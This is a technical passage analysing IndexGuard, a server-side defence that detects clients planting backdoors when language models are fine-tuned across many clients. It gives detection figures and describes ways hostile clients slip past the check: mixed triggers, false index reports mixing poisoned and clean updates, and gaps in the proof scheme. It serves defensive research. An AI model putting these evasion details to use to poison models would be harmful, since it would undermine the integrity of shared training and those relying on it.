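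In the main tests, 6 of 30 clients were hostile and poisoned 5% of their data. IndexGuard classified 98.2% to 100% of clients correctly across ten combinations of dataset and trigger, whereas accepting every client would have scored 80%. Accuracy fell slightly in larger groups. With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, it was 95.4% for rare-word triggers and at least 97.5% for the other three kinds. Unlike Safe-FedLLM's classifier, IndexGuard does not need labelled attacks.

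Removing the suspicious clients also kept the backdoor's success rate low during training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.1% to 89.5% in one task and from 69.0% to 65.1% in another. Dogani and colleagues attribute this drop to the absence of the data that the removed clients would have contributed. The index reports added about 7% to communication time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

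In one test with 9 hostile and 21 honest clients, the average overlap was 0.33 among hostile clients, 0.29 among honest ones and 0.24 between the two groups. The groups are distinct, but the hostile one is only slightly more cohesive. If the server found exactly these two clusters, the median cohesion would be 0.31 and the limit 0.36. The published rule would then keep the hostile clients, because their cohesion of 0.33 is below the limit. To remove them, an operator would have to choose a lower cut-off, which could also remove more honest groups.

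### Mixed triggers and false reports

Hostile clients with different triggers may not form one cohesive cluster. For this case, Dogani and colleagues extended the rule so that the server also removes clusters with unusually little overlap with the largest one. The results depended on which triggers the clients combined:

| Triggers in use | Clients classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence and rare word | 96.7% | 0.944 |
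| Fixed sentence and grammatical pattern | 100% | 1.000 |
| Rare word and grammatical pattern | 90.0% | 0.833 |
| All three | 93.3% | 0.888 |

AUC measures how well the scores separate hostile clients from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The figures are consistent with a test of 30 clients, 9 of them hostile, in which every error was a missed hostile client. If so, in the worst case, three of the nine hostile clients remained in the average.

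The extended rule also removes a cluster in every round. If no cluster meets either condition, the server drops the cluster that overlaps least with the largest one. Honest clients with unusual data could therefore lose their influence even when nobody attacks.

The basic protocol relies on clients to report their indices truthfully. In another test, hostile clients mixed indices from a poisoned update with indices from a clean one.

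| Share of differing indices taken from the poisoned update | AUC | Attack success after 10 rounds, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 55.1% |
| 30% | 0.69 | 62.6% |
| 40% | 0.94 | 66.5% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 82.4% |

Dogani and colleagues see a trade-off between hiding a backdoor and making it strong. But even the best-hidden attack, which IndexGuard detected little better than chance, worked more than half the time. The reported indices also never enter the average, so a false report cannot by itself weaken a backdoor. The trade-off holds only if the client's update matches its report, which the basic protocol does not check.

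Their proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The client commits to its update and proves that the indices it reported are those of the update's largest entries. In a prototype, each proof took about 4 seconds to produce and 0.9 seconds to check, but the update had only 32 numbers, while the query and value adapters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 3.4 million at rank 8. The server would also need proof that the committed update is the one that enters secure aggregation, which the published construction does not provide. The researchers acknowledge that a truthful report does not show that the client trained on clean data.

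### What the indices may reveal

The indices of a client's largest changes depend on its training data, so they may reveal something about that data. A server could, for example, train adapters on known texts and check which ones produce indices similar to the client's. The overlap between clients' indices alone suggests which clients hold similar data. How much a server could learn in practice is unknown, and the IndexGuard paper's appendix on this question contains only a heading.

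Another appendix proposes a partial protection. In each round, all clients use the same secret key to turn every index into a code. Equal indices give equal codes, so the server can still measure overlap without knowing which coordinates the codes stand for. But if one client gives the server the key, the server can compute the codes for all 3.4 million indices within seconds and look up the originals. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to future work.

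This protection is not yet compatible with the proofs. In the published proof construction, each client draws its own secret numbers for the codes, so the same index gets a different code from each client and the server cannot measure overlap. The prototype avoids this by making the indices public.

### Sparse updates and overheated devices

A client that sends a top-k update already reveals its indices, so IndexGuard's comparison would need little or no extra upload. But secure aggregation would protect such a client poorly. If only one client sends a coordinate, the sum for that coordinate is that client's own value, and the server can tell from the indices which client sent it. This can happen often when each client sends only a small fraction of the coordinates. Sending masked values for every coordinate would prevent it but use up the bandwidth that sparsity saves.

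A random mask shared by all clients, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, would solve both problems. But the clients' supports would then be identical, so each client would have to separately report its largest coordinates within the mask.

Frozen layers could also make honest clients look like a coordinated group. Suppose each client reports 5% of the adapter's coordinates, at random positions within the layers it trained. Two cool devices that train every layer would overlap by 5% on average. Two hot devices that train only the last fifth of the layers would overlap by 25% on average, even if their data had nothing in common. With two clusters, IndexGuard's rule requires a cohesion difference of only 10 points, so the server could remove a minority of hot devices as suspected attackers.

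FedGraph has the opposite problem, because similar clients look different when they send different fractions of their coordinates. If two clients compute the same update but one sends 5% of the coordinates and the other sends 50%, their cosine similarity is about 0.55 for normally distributed coordinates. FedGraph requires 0.8 for a link, so it could miss hostile clients that work together. Comparing only the layers that both clients trained, with the same number of coordinates from each, should reduce both errors, but neither method has been tested this way.
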